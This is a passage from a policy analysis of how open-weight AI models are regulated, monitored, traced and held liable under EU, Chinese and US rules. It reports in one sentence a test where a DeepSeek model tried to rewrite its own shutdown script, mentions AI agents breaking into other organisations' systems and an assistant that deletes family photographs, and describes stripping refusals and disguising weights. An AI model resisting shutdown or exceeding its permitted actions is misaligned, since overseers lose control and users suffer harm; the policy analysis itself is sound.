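| 4. Decide whether the risks are acceptable | As written before release, but withdrawal and recall need adapting |
| 5. Put safety mitigations in place | Needs adapting, and is the hardest to meet |
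| 6. Protect the model from theft | As written, until the provider publishes the weights |
| 7. Report on the model to the AI Office | As written |
| 8. Assign responsibility within the company | As written |
| 9. Report serious incidents | Needs adapting |
| 10. Keep records and publish summaries | As written |

Six of the ten need no change. Most of these six concern planning, paperwork and management, which are no harder for open-weight providers than for others.

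The testing requirements suit open-weight models well. Signatories must test their models at least as skilfully as likely misusers would, with fine-tuning as one suggested method, and must check whether their safeguards survive attacks, including fine-tuning. For a model with published weights, this amounts to a worst-case evaluation. Independent evaluators must normally test the model too, unless it is no riskier than one that has already been through the process, or the signatory has looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

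The fifth commitment, the hardest to meet, requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", taking into account how the company releases the model. Of the measures the Code suggests, an open-weight provider can clean the training data or hold the weights back at first. But it can't rely on filters, and a determined modifier can undo any safeguards in the weights.

An open-weight provider can still comply, because the Code allows it to proceed if the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin that accounts for people disabling the safeguards. In practice, it would have to show that the risks are acceptable without most of those safeguards. If it can't, it should not release the weights. However, each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so two signatories could reach opposite decisions about the same model.

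### Weight security

Samwald and colleagues require signatories to protect a model's weights until they publish or securely delete them.

They also exempt any model that is less capable than at least one open-weight model. This is reasonable up to a point, because a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than one that is free to download. But each powerful open release can end the duty to protect some closed models, including those of companies that had no part in the release. The exemption also refers to capabilities in general, and a closed model that is weaker overall could still be more capable in a dangerous area, such as biology.

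The rules for skipping other parts of the process are stricter. A company may do less testing if its model is no riskier than a "safe reference model", which must have passed a full risk assessment or been on the market before the Code came out. There must also be no other good reason to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable. A competitor's reckless release therefore wouldn't qualify as a reference for new models, but it could still remove the duty to protect weaker models from theft.

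### Monitoring and reporting after release

The Code requires monitoring after release but doesn't prescribe the method. Its examples include user feedback, bug bounties, anonymous reporting channels, and watching software repositories, public forums and known malware to see how people use the model. An open-weight provider can do all of these. The Code also explicitly allows it to give outside evaluators access by publishing the weights. But signatories must also offer evaluators the version with the fewest safeguards, which a company may prefer to share privately.

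The monitoring period lasts until the model's "retirement" from the market. For a hosted model, this is when the company shuts it down. It isn't clear whether the duty to monitor ends when the developer of an open-weight model deletes the files from its own page but others keep sharing copies. The duty should continue as long as people commonly use the model.

Incident reporting has a similar problem. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. The period starts when the company learns that its model was involved, so an open-weight provider that never finds out doesn't miss a deadline. To make finding out more likely, the Code requires signatories to check police and media reports and to tell modifiers, deployers and users how to report incidents.

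The most serious weakness of these rules for open-weight models is when reports are due. A company must give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules, its report on a model by the time it releases the model. If the Office believes that the company is acting in good faith, the full report can come up to 15 business days later, with a shorter one in the meantime. This is a modest concession for a hosted model, but for an open-weight model, officials might read the full results three weeks after the weights became available to download. The simplest improvement would be to require the full report some weeks before any release of weights.

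### The position in December 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office has only had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). It can demand information, test models, require a provider to reduce risks or recall a model, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A recall order could make a developer take down its own copies of an open-weight model, but not copies held by others. Providers of models that were on the EU market before August 2025, which would include DeepSeek-R1, have until August 2027 to comply.

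The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for providers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports that there were more than 30 recipients and that some questions concerned copyright and missing training summaries. The copyright and training-summary duties also apply to open-source providers. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, names those two companies as recipients, but their requests followed incidents in which their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, not releases of weights.

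Companies that build products on somebody else's model can also complain to the European Commission if they think its provider has broken the rules. This could be useful for open-weight models, since these companies may notice a missing training summary before an official does. The AI Office will probably need the help. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts its evaluation unit at 36 people, while Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation that at least 160 people should supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

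The "digital omnibus", a law amending the AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026. Its best-known change affects AI systems in high-risk uses, not models. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the rules for certain high-risk systems will now apply from December 2027, and those for systems built into regulated products from August 2028. The main duties for model providers remain. A week after the omnibus took effect, the Commission still listed duties on documentation, copyright policies, training summaries and managing systemic risks. The one-third threshold comes from the Commission's guidelines, so the Commission can change it without a new law.

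The omnibus also affects who supervises products built on open models. CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) explains that the AI Office has exclusive responsibility for a system if the same provider developed both the system and the general-purpose model behind it. Exceptions include law enforcement and financial institutions. If Mistral builds a chatbot on its own model, the AI Office will normally supervise both. If a small software company builds one on Mistral's published weights, a national authority will normally supervise the chatbot, while the AI Office supervises the model.

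Several developers that publish weights have signed the Code. In September 2026, the signatories listed in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* included Mistral, OpenAI and Amazon, as well as Google, Microsoft and IBM, which have published the weights of some smaller models. xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security.

The list of signatories included Amazon, which makes Ergo, but not Meta, Nvidia or the leading Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI. Meta had refused to sign in 2025, claiming that the Code restricts innovation (Kroet, 2025). Companies that did not sign still have to obey the Act if they offer their models in the EU. They have to show the AI Office by other means how they comply, and can expect more requests for information and for access to their models. Once a model's weights are public, the AI Office will mostly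 need information that it can't download, such as the developer's training methods and test results.

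## Who can still monitor and intervene after release

Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, but several organisations can still see some of what happens to it and prevent some of the harm. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (2024) was an early attempt to divide this work among them. The non-profit wrote it after holding a workshop with GitHub. The "value chain" is the series of organisations that a model passes through on its way to users. The guidance distinguishes model providers (roughly, developers), model adapters (modifiers), hosting services and application developers (deployers). Cloud providers and governments also have some power.

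| Actor | What it can see | What it can stop | Where its reach ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Use of its own hosted version, public derivatives, and whatever people report | Its own downloads and hosted service | Copies that others hold |
| Modifier | Its own training data and test results | Publication of its own version | Versions that others build from it |
| Hosting platform | Uploads, download counts and account details | Downloads from its site | Other sites, and files people already have |
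| Cloud provider | Who rents its machines and how much they use, and also the prompts if it runs the model itself | Accounts and rented machines | Other clouds, and customers' own hardware |
| Deployer | Prompts, answers and complaints in its own product | Its own use of the model | Everybody else's use |
| Government | Whatever it tests, demands or investigates | Companies and people in its jurisdiction | Foreign sites and private copies |

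### Developers and modifiers

A developer has logs for the version it hosts, but for everyone else's copies it depends on what people publish or choose to tell it. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes an extreme case in which the US government can run OpenAI's gpt-oss on classified networks with no outside connection, without dealing with OpenAI or negotiating a usage policy. That independence is a large part of the appeal of open weights for a security agency, but it also means OpenAI knows as little about the agency's copy as it does about a fraudster's.

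The developer's most important decision therefore comes before release. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), DeepSeek published a policy on 3 December under which a model cleared for its hosted service needs separate approval for open release. DeepSeek mostly uses the MIT licence, which imposes almost no conditions on users, so it gives up contractual as well as technical control when it publishes the weights.

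A modifier is often the only one who knows what it changed. Suppose an insurance company fine-tunes an open-weight model on past claims and finds that the new version sometimes reveals customers' names. It can decide not to release that version or, if it already has, withdraw it and warn the people who downloaded it. But many modifiers are individuals with no staff and no legal duty to test anything, and people who deliberately remove a model's refusals won't warn anyone.

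### Hosting platforms

Hosting platforms come closest to a central point of control, because they can see many of a model's derivatives in one place and delete them. ModelScope, for example, has more than 170,000 models and more than 25 million users, according to its *AI 开源生态的全球价值与实践探索* (2026).

If a basic safety test took one machine an hour, 1,000 machines could test all of ModelScope's models in about a week. A large company could afford that, but the biggest models need several machines each, and a worst-case evaluation takes much longer than an hour. A platform would do better to concentrate on the most downloaded models and on derivatives of models that were already close to a risk threshold. To find those derivatives, it has to know which models were derived from which.

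Halting downloads only slows a model's spread, so a platform needs to act quickly. If people download a model at a steady rate, a platform that removes it after two days prevents more than nine-tenths of the first month's downloads. But anyone who had already downloaded it could upload it elsewhere.

Platforms may also have a conflict of interest. Alibaba helped found ModelScope and publishes its own Qwen models there, so removing one of them could be awkward.

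### Cloud providers and deployers

A cloud provider that only rents out machines knows who is paying and how much hardware they use, but it doesn't normally look at what they use the hardware for. A provider that runs an open-weight model itself and sells access to it can read prompts, filter them and ban users, much as the developer of a closed model can.

Those filters can make a considerable difference. ChinaTechNews describes a Concordia AI test in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's safeguards and 12% of the time with them. This result concerns a model misbehaving on its own rather than a person misusing it, and a criminal can choose a provider with weaker filters.

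Cloud providers matter most for the largest models, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which most people can run only on somebody else's machines. But a provider can do nothing about a small model running on a laptop or a group that can afford its own servers.

Deployers see their own use of a model better than anyone else, but imperfectly. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, the NIST report by Rao and colleagues, covers closed models as well as open ones. It describes organisations that don't know which AI systems their staff use, partly because some employees use personal accounts even when they have an approved tool. A hospital might monitor its own model carefully while a doctor pastes patients' notes into a different one.

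Even a deployer that notices a problem may be unable to share the evidence. Activity logs can contain personal data that the deployer can't legally share without consent, and privacy promises to business customers can also prevent it from sharing logs.

### Tracing a derivative to its parent

The easiest way to find out where a model came from is to ask the person who uploaded it. Hugging Face lets people who modify a model name the one they started from, and they have little reason to name the wrong one unless they are hiding something.

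If the uploader doesn't name the original model, an investigator can compare the weights. Training normally starts from random numbers, so two models trained separately won't have matching weights, even if they share an architecture. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly. If a suspicious model's weights are nearly identical to GLM-5.2's, someone almost certainly made it from GLM-5.2.

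Someone who modifies a model can try to hide which model it came from. Reordering the model's internal units, and rearranging the connections between them to match, leaves its answers unchanged but defeats a simple comparison of weights. More sophisticated comparisons can look for the reordering and reverse it. They can't detect distillation, because a distilled model learns from the original model's answers and never contains its weights.

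A comparison also requires both sets of weights, which an investigator won't have if the suspicious model is available only through an API. Before release, a developer can prepare for this by training its model to give a strange reply to a secret prompt. It can later send that prompt to any service it suspects. The developer can also watermark the weights by slightly changing some of them in a pattern that only it can recognise. Further training can weaken both marks, and a service can filter out the strange reply.

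The UK AI Security Institute says that people can get around these methods with some effort, but that the methods could still be useful, much like fingerprints in a criminal investigation. It thinks the main barrier is getting hosting platforms to adopt them. The comparison with fingerprints is a little generous, because a mark in the weights identifies only the model, not the person who used it.

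### Marking what a model writes

A developer can also mark the text a model produces. In one common design, the software uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into two halves before the model writes each word, and makes words from one half (the "green" half) slightly more likely. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can count the green words. If a text has *n* words and *g* of them are green, the test is:

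*score = (g − n/2) ÷ (√n/2)*

An ordinary 200-word text should have about 100 green words. If a text has 140, its score is 40 ÷ 7.07, or about 5.7. A score that high would occur by chance less than once in ten million texts.

Watermarking text by favouring certain "green" words works well on a hosted model, but the software that does this is separate from the weights, so someone running their own copy can leave it out. A developer can instead train the model to favour those words, but fine-tuning may remove the preference, and a user can always have another model rewrite the text. Rao and colleagues cite a similar warning that hostile users can easily remove watermarks from AI-generated text.

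Many people won't bother to remove watermarks or the identifying data attached to files, so both are still useful for research. The UK AI Security Institute says they help researchers study how AI-generated content spreads, including content from open-weight models. They can show roughly how common a model's output is, but text without a mark wasn't necessarily written by a person.

### Watching public repositories

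Developers, platforms and researchers can also look for dangerous derivatives directly. They can search for new versions of a model, check the descriptions for words such as "uncensored", and download and test the popular versions. This takes few resources, requires nobody's permission, and can show how quickly people removed a new model's refusals.

Download counts are a poor measure of use. A company may download a model once and serve it to a million customers, while an automated system may download the same file every night. This kind of monitoring also misses unpublished derivatives, which probably include the most carefully made criminal ones. A search that finds no dangerous versions is therefore only weak evidence that none exist.

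### Reporting incidents

Suppose a small firm has fine-tuned Larch Mini to summarise patients' notes, and a hospital finds that the summaries sometimes leave out allergies. The hospital has to tell the firm. The firm then has to work out whether its own training caused the fault. If the fault was already in Larch Mini, the firm has to tell the developer, and the developer has to reach everyone else who built on the model.

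Rao and colleagues found problems at almost every step of this kind of process. AI has no central body for reporting incidents, and each public database uses its own criteria. People at NIST's workshops were unsure where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw, and what to do after detecting something unusual. Experts also disagree about what counts as an AI incident. One participant complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage, so the missing allergies might never appear in a database unless a newspaper reported a patient's story.

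Most of these problems also affect closed models, but the developer of a closed model can search its own logs when it receives a report. Larch Mini's developer may have only the hospital's description.

### Why a corrected version reaches only some users

Suppose Larch Mini's developer finds the fault and publishes a corrected version. The hospital's model would still leave out allergies because it is a separate file. The firm would have to fine-tune the corrected version, repeat its tests and persuade the hospital to install the result. Each derivative needs its own update. If GLM-5.3 were corrected, for example, somebody would have to make each of its compressed versions again. People who misuse a model have no reason to install a correction.

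The UK AI Security Institute suggests replacing a harmful model with a safer one so that the old one becomes obsolete sooner. This should work best if the replacement is also better at ordinary tasks, because people will then switch even if they haven't heard about the fault. But a more capable replacement may bring new risks.

### Whether licence restrictions travel

Some developers try to control later use through a licence, for example by forbidding use for surveillance. A licence can require modifiers to pass the restriction on, but it can't ensure that they do. If four out of five modifiers kept the restriction at each generation, only about half of third-generation derivatives (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) would still display it.

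The developer might still have a legal claim after the notice disappears, but people can't follow terms they have never seen, and few developers will search thousands of derivatives for missing notices. Without enforcement, a licence mainly influences companies that were already inclined to read it. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes combining better information about a model with shared norms and legal terms, which developers and platforms could introduce themselves. It acknowledges that these measures also need technical means of detecting misuse, strong enforcement and suitable laws.

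### China's Framework 3.0

China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* on 14 September 2026. The framework calls for distinct safety responsibilities for developers, service providers and users. It warns that people may remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safeguards, and that nobody can update or repair every copy. It also criticises closed models because their developers design the safeguards alone, outsiders struggle to audit them and users can't adjust them.

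The framework expects companies to build safety into every stage of a product, from design and development to launch, operation and retirement, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). A developer that publishes weights can do this only up to launch.

For open-source communities, the framework calls for stronger safety management of the open-source ecosystem and its supply chain and prohibits certain conduct in downloading and using open models, according to the interviewer in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). The framework isn't law, but the legal scholar Wen Yuheng says there that regulators can still use it to assess companies. ModelScope therefore has good reason to follow it, but an anonymous user who has downloaded a model has very little.

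Chinese officials and industry groups also see gaps in monitoring. 央广网 quotes an official from the country's internet regulator as saying that China urgently needs regular specialist tests for contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and tests of how well safeguards work. A representative of a cybersecurity industry alliance wants trade bodies to send incident notices to users and security companies. Such notices would address one of the problems NIST found in the United States, but only if someone reports the incidents.

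### Export controls

Export controls require a company to get a licence before it sends a technology abroad or shares it with foreigners. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, describes an order that the US Commerce Department issued on 12 June 2026. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both hosted models for everyone. The order would not have disabled downloaded copies.

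The Biden administration's rule of January 2025 covered advanced chips and the weights of some closed models but excluded weights that anyone could download, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025.

A government could instead require a licence before publication, on the grounds that putting weights on the internet exports them to every country at once. This would effectively ban the open release of any model that failed to get a licence. Just Security objects that developers would have to check who their users were, which would destroy open access, and that export controls do little about misuse at home. American courts might also object. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) calls the legal status of weights as speech unclear and recommends building free-speech protections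 into any licensing scheme regardless.

Chinese models pose a different problem because their weights are entering the United States rather than leaving it. MacCarthy writes in Tech Policy Press that some officials had suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models in retaliation for the alleged copying of American models through distillation. The US government can make it harder for Moonshot to buy American chips, but it can't stop the company from publishing model weights from Beijing.

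Chips are easier to control than model weights. A paper also called *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) compares weights to encryption software, which anyone can copy, and contrasts them with centrifuges, which somebody has to build and ship. It recommends moving controls to hardware, with protections against abuse such as independent audits, expiry dates and a requirement that several countries agree before activating a restriction. Hardware controls could slow the development of the next model, since training takes enormous numbers of chips. They would do much less about a model that is already public, because running or fine-tuning it takes far less hardware.

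### Bans through platforms and cloud providers

A government can also order hosting platforms and cloud providers to drop a model. Copies may still escape the ban, because one person can put the files on a foreign site or share them directly with other computers, and nobody knows how many copies exist. *Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) raises the question of whether anyone could implement a ban at all.

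A ban may also make the remaining use harder to monitor. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that closing access, on its own, moves the security problem to places that are less visible and less well governed. If Hugging Face had to delete a model, it would lose the download counts, the user reports and the chance to remove the worst derivatives.

Supporters of a ban can reply that most users depend on a few services. A company putting Kimi K3.1 Pro into a product needs a reliable source for the weights, a cloud provider to run them and lawyers who will approve the plan. If Hugging Face and the big American clouds dropped the model, few law-abiding firms would look for another copy. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) opposes export controls that don't achieve their aims, but also recommends that policymakers pay more attention to the firms that provide access to models.

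A ban on a released model is likely to stop a larger share of lawful users than criminal ones, since criminals have more reason to hunt for a copy and less reason to worry about breaking one more rule. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 organisations use a model, ten of them for crime. A ban might persuade 950 of the 990 lawful users to stop, but only four of the ten criminal ones. That would end about 95% of the model's use but leave most of the crime.

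A ban could work fairly well against a hidden backdoor in a foreign model, or against American companies becoming dependent on a foreign supplier, because the government mainly needs lawful users to comply. It is a poor way to prevent cyberattacks because it wouldn't reach private copies. An order against derivatives made specifically for crime would have the same limit, but it would be easier to justify because lawful users would lose almost nothing.

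In *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, MacCarthy (2026) favors mandatory safety testing for every model. Platforms and cloud providers could use the results to decide which already public models deserve the most attention.

### Exclusion from federal contracts

A government can also decline to buy products that use certain models. In November 2026, the chairs of two US House committees proposed barring Chinese open-weight models from federal contract work, as The Record reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. This would be easier to enforce than a general ban, because contractors can lose their payment if they break their agreement.

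It is hard to find out which products contain the models. A contractor may buy software from a firm that fine-tuned Qwen and renamed it. The rule would also have to specify whether an American company's derivative of a Chinese model still counts as Chinese, and whether enough further training could change that. If every derivative counts, contractors will need declarations from their suppliers, and officials will need ways to check those declarations, such as comparing weights.

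Excluding models by country also does little about misuse. Contractors would still be free to use an American model that never refuses requests, and criminals wouldn't be affected. Exclusion makes more sense as protection against backdoors and foreign influence in the government's own systems. Even there, testing the particular model would provide better evidence than its country of origin, though testing might miss a well-hidden backdoor.

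The Trump administration was also considering disclosure requirements for American companies that use Chinese models, according to Maxwell (2026), in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks*. Disclosure would make an exclusion easier to enforce. It would also be useful without one, and for American models too, because officials would at least know which companies to warn if someone found a serious fault in a widely used open-weight model.

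## Who answers for harm done with a modified model

Some people will suffer harm from modified models whatever developers, platforms and governments do after a release, and they will want somebody to answer for it. One party may have caused the harm, another may have been able to prevent it, and a third may have to pay for it.

Suppose a fraudster empties a pensioner's bank account using a version of Larch Mini modified to remove its refusals. The fraudster caused the loss, but the developer might have prevented it by keeping the weights private, and a hosting platform might have prevented it by deleting the modified version. A court could still find that neither owes the pensioner anything. Someone who did nothing wrong can also be liable. For example, an employer generally has to pay for an employee's careless driving at work, even if it could not have stopped the crash.

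### Responsibility follows control

Dries Buytaert, the founder of Drupal, a free program for running websites, defends open developers in *Responsibility follows control*, an essay published on dri.es in July 2026. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. Whether an AI model can do harm depends on people's choices, such as which data and tools it can reach and whether somebody must approve its actions.
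2. Whoever controls a choice should answer for it.
3. Open weights divide these choices. The developer controls training, testing and release. The hosting platform controls its checks on files and what it displays about a model's origin. The company that builds a product controls its permissions and logs, and users control deliberate misuse.
4. So responsibility should be divided too, and several of these people may share it for one incident.

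The first premise works well for accidents. A coding agent, for example, can't delete a database it was never given access to. The premise works less well for misuse, because the person who sets the permissions may be the attacker, and some harmful help, such as instructions for making a weapon, needs no permissions.

Buytaert uses Drupal to support the second premise. The project isn't responsible for a fraudulent website that somebody builds with its code, but it is responsible for how it handles security flaws, and it keeps them private until a fix is ready. The comparison is fair for most models. It is weaker for a model that can break into a network on its own, because that model can give an attacker a skill he lacked, while Drupal doesn't do this for a fraudster.

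He also compares AI with driving. Governments set safety standards for cars and license drivers, and in many American states a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone. The bar example helps his opponents more than him, because the bar is liable for its decision to serve the customer, given what it could see at the time, even though it has no control over the customer once he drives away.

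### Release as an exercise of control

On the opposing view, the developer should answer for any misuse it could foresee, because it had complete control of the model when it decided to publish the weights and knew that people routinely remove refusals from open models. If responsibility depended only on who controls the model at the time of the harm, a developer could reduce its own responsibility by publishing the weights, even though publishing them makes the harm hardest to stop.

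A model bill on product liability from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, comes close to this view. It treats the developer of a frontier model as its manufacturer unless somebody else "substantially and unforeseeably alters" it. Removing a model's refusals is highly foreseeable, so the developer would presumably still count as the manufacturer of the modified version.

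Defenders of open release can reply that foreseeable misuse should not be enough to make a developer liable, because anyone who publishes a general-purpose tool can foresee that somebody will misuse it. If developers had to pay for the harm every time, a university could hardly afford to publish a model, and criminals would switch to one whose developer was beyond the reach of local courts. Buytaert warns that rules only the largest laboratories can satisfy may protect them from competition without making anyone safer.

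A developer that foresaw misuse of its model should be blamed for the harm only if it was also careless in publishing the weights. It took reasonable care if it tested what others could make from the weights and found little added danger before publishing, but not if it skipped the tests.

Buytaert also holds developers responsible for testing and for the decision to release, which narrows the disagreement considerably. He accepts that once a developer publishes a model that could greatly help someone cause a catastrophe, nobody may be able to prevent one. He would let a government block a release only with clear evidence that the model would make such harm much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. As of July, he had seen no public evidence of an open-weight model that dangerous. The remaining dispute is mostly about ordinary crime, such as fraud, where he holds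 the user responsible and his opponents also hold the developer responsible.

### Three cases

A clinic fine-tunes Larch Mini on its appointment notes to answer patients' questions. The notes are harmless, but the training weakens the model's safeguards, which can happen even with harmless data. The original model would have told patients to ask a doctor about doses, but the clinic's version tells a patient to double a dose of blood thinner, and the patient bleeds badly.

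*The anonymous modifier.* Somebody removes Larch Mini's refusals and uploads the modified model under a false name. A gang uses it to break into a hospital's network and lock its records. The hospital has to postpone an operation, and the patient's condition gets much worse.

A reseller fine-tunes Larch Mini to ask fewer questions before it acts, and sells access to it as an assistant for home computers. A customer asks the assistant to free up disk space, and it deletes ten years of family photographs.

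| Case | If responsibility follows control | If release counts as control | Whom the victim can find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | Mainly the clinic, which chose the task, the data and the checks | The clinic, and the developer too if it gave no warning | The clinic, and usually the developer |
| Anonymous modifier | The gang and the modifier | The gang, the modifier, and the developer if publishing was careless | Usually only the developer and the hosting platform |
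| Reseller | The company | Mainly the company | The company |

The two views nearly agree about the reseller, which can filter the model's output, read the logs and withdraw the product, much like the developer of a closed model. They also mostly agree about the clinic, which could have repeated the safety tests or had a nurse check any answer about doses. But Tse and colleagues list the accidental loss of safeguards among the known risks of open release, so a developer would have little excuse for publishing no warning about it.

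Responsibility is hardest to assign when whoever modified the model is anonymous, because the people most to blame can't be found and those who can be found had a much smaller part in the harm. Holding the developer responsible may get the injured patient some money, but the developer's ability to pay isn't evidence that it did anything wrong.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's revised *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Models published earlier, such as GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, probably stay under the 1985 directive, which left unclear whether software counted as a product. A new product built on one of them would come under the new rules.

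Under the directive, an injured person has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that anybody was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the person only needs to show that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the damage. The patient in the clinic case wouldn't have to explain how Larch Mini works internally.

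Under the directive, software counts as a product however people get it, and providers of AI systems count as manufacturers. It is less clear whether a file of weights alone is software. The directive excludes mere information, such as the content of an e-book or source code by itself, and weights are only numbers until another program runs them. A court will probably treat weights as software, since people download them in order to run them, but a developer could argue otherwise.

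The directive compensates only individuals. It covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not property used exclusively for work or data used for professional purposes. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, so the pensioner couldn't use it to recover the stolen savings. The hospital couldn't claim for its locked records, though its patient could claim for the injury.

### Open-source models under the directive

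The EU's directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so a hobbyist or non-profit laboratory that uploads a model would normally be exempt. But the directive does cover products that a business gives away in the course of its trade. Larch Mini's developer sells a hosted version of the same model, so a court could well decide that the free weights are part of its business.

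A company that builds exempt software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects, and the original author is not. If Larch Mini had come from a non-profit laboratory, the reseller would have had to pay for the lost photographs even if the fault was in the original weights. The exemption therefore moves liability to whoever makes money from the model, which seems fair, but it leaves no one liable for a model that nobody makes money from.

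### When a modifier becomes the manufacturer

A person who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service commercially, becomes the manufacturer of a new product. Unless other product safety rules set their own threshold, a modification is substantial if it meets two conditions:

- It changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment didn't foresee.
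- It changes the nature of the hazard, creates a new one or increases the risk.

This test suits open weights better than the AI Act's one-third rule because it is based on danger rather than computing power. A few minutes of fine-tuning could be enough to meet the test.

The first condition, however, could leave a careful developer with more liability than a careless one. A developer that ran a worst-case evaluation has foreseen that people will remove the model's refusals, so removing them may not count as a substantial modification, and the modifier may not become the manufacturer. If the developer never considered tampering, the modifier is more likely to take over the liability. The directive's introduction describes the test without mentioning foresight, which gives courts some room to avoid this result.

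The meaning of "control" is a bigger uncertainty. The directive treats a modification as within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer "authorises or consents to" it. An open licence gives everyone permission to modify the model. If a court counts that as consent, Larch Mini's developer could be liable for faults that others introduced in thousands of derivatives it has never seen.

Under the directive, a manufacturer doesn't consent to someone adding a component merely by making it technically possible or by failing to prohibit it. An open licence goes further because it expressly permits modification. Requiring consent to the particular modification would be more sensible, but the directive doesn't clearly require it.

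### The three cases in Europe

The reseller's customer has the easiest claim. The company sells the assistant under its own name, so it is the manufacturer. It would owe the customer the cost of restoring the photographs unless the customer had a backup.

In the clinic case, the fine-tuning turned a general assistant into a source of medical advice and made it more dangerous, so the clinic probably counts as a manufacturer too. A modifier can escape liability by proving that the damage came from a part of the product it didn't affect. This defence makes sense for a car with a new engine and old brakes, but fine-tuning can change weights throughout a model, so the clinic would struggle to show that the bad advice came from a part it hadn't affected. The patient could also sue the developer, but would have to show that Larch Mini was already defective when it came out, which is difficult if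 every open-weight model has the same weakness.

The patient whose operation the hospital postponed has the weakest position. A hobbyist who uploads a model for free after removing its refusals is probably exempt, even if the police find them. Under the directive, a manufacturer whose product was defective is no less liable because a criminal contributed to the harm. But nobody knows how to make refusals that survive determined tampering, so a court may find that the public isn't entitled to expect them, and so that the original model wasn't defective.

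The patient may have a stronger claim against the maker of the hospital's own software. Under the directive, a third party's exploitation of a security flaw doesn't excuse the manufacturer, and manufacturers remain liable if they fail to supply necessary security updates. If the gang got in through such a flaw, the software's maker could be liable regardless of which model the gang used.

People harmed by a foreign developer's model can sue its importer or authorised representative in the EU. But a free download may have no importer, and the AI Act doesn't require providers of exempt open-source models to appoint a representative, so there may be no one in Europe to sue.

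People and companies that the directive doesn't help have to rely on national laws, which usually require proof of fault. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make claims under these laws easier, but withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss the gaps this left, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the chain from developer to user. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers were divided in October over whether to revive the proposed rules.

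### Negligence in the United States

In the United States, people harmed by a modified model rely mainly on state law. To win a negligence claim, they must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused reasonably foreseeable harm. No court appears to have decided how these requirements apply to a modified open-weight model, so any prediction depends on older cases.

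One of these, *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), gives a rough formula for carelessness. A defendant is careless if it fails to take a precaution even though

*cost of the precaution < probability of harm × size of the loss*

Suppose the clinic could have repeated the safety tests for $5,000, and that skipping them created a 1% chance of an injury worth $2 million. The expected loss is $20,000, which is more than the tests would have cost, so the clinic was careless. A warning about fine-tuning would have cost the developer almost nothing, so leaving it out may have been careless as well. Withholding the weights is a much more burdensome precaution, because everyone who would have used them loses the benefit. A court would need evidence of a very large danger before it called publication itself careless.

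The developer can also argue that somebody else committed the crime. American courts traditionally treated a deliberate crime as breaking the chain of causation, but many now ask whether the crime was foreseeable, especially if the risk of it made the defendant's conduct careless. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), California's Supreme Court held a radio station liable after teenage listeners, racing to reach a disc jockey for a prize, forced another driver off the road.

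Larch Mini's developer is in a better position than the station, which had encouraged the race. But if the developer's own tests showed that a stripped version could break into networks, it can't easily claim to be surprised when one does. This could discourage developers from testing, unless courts also treat a failure to test as evidence of carelessness.

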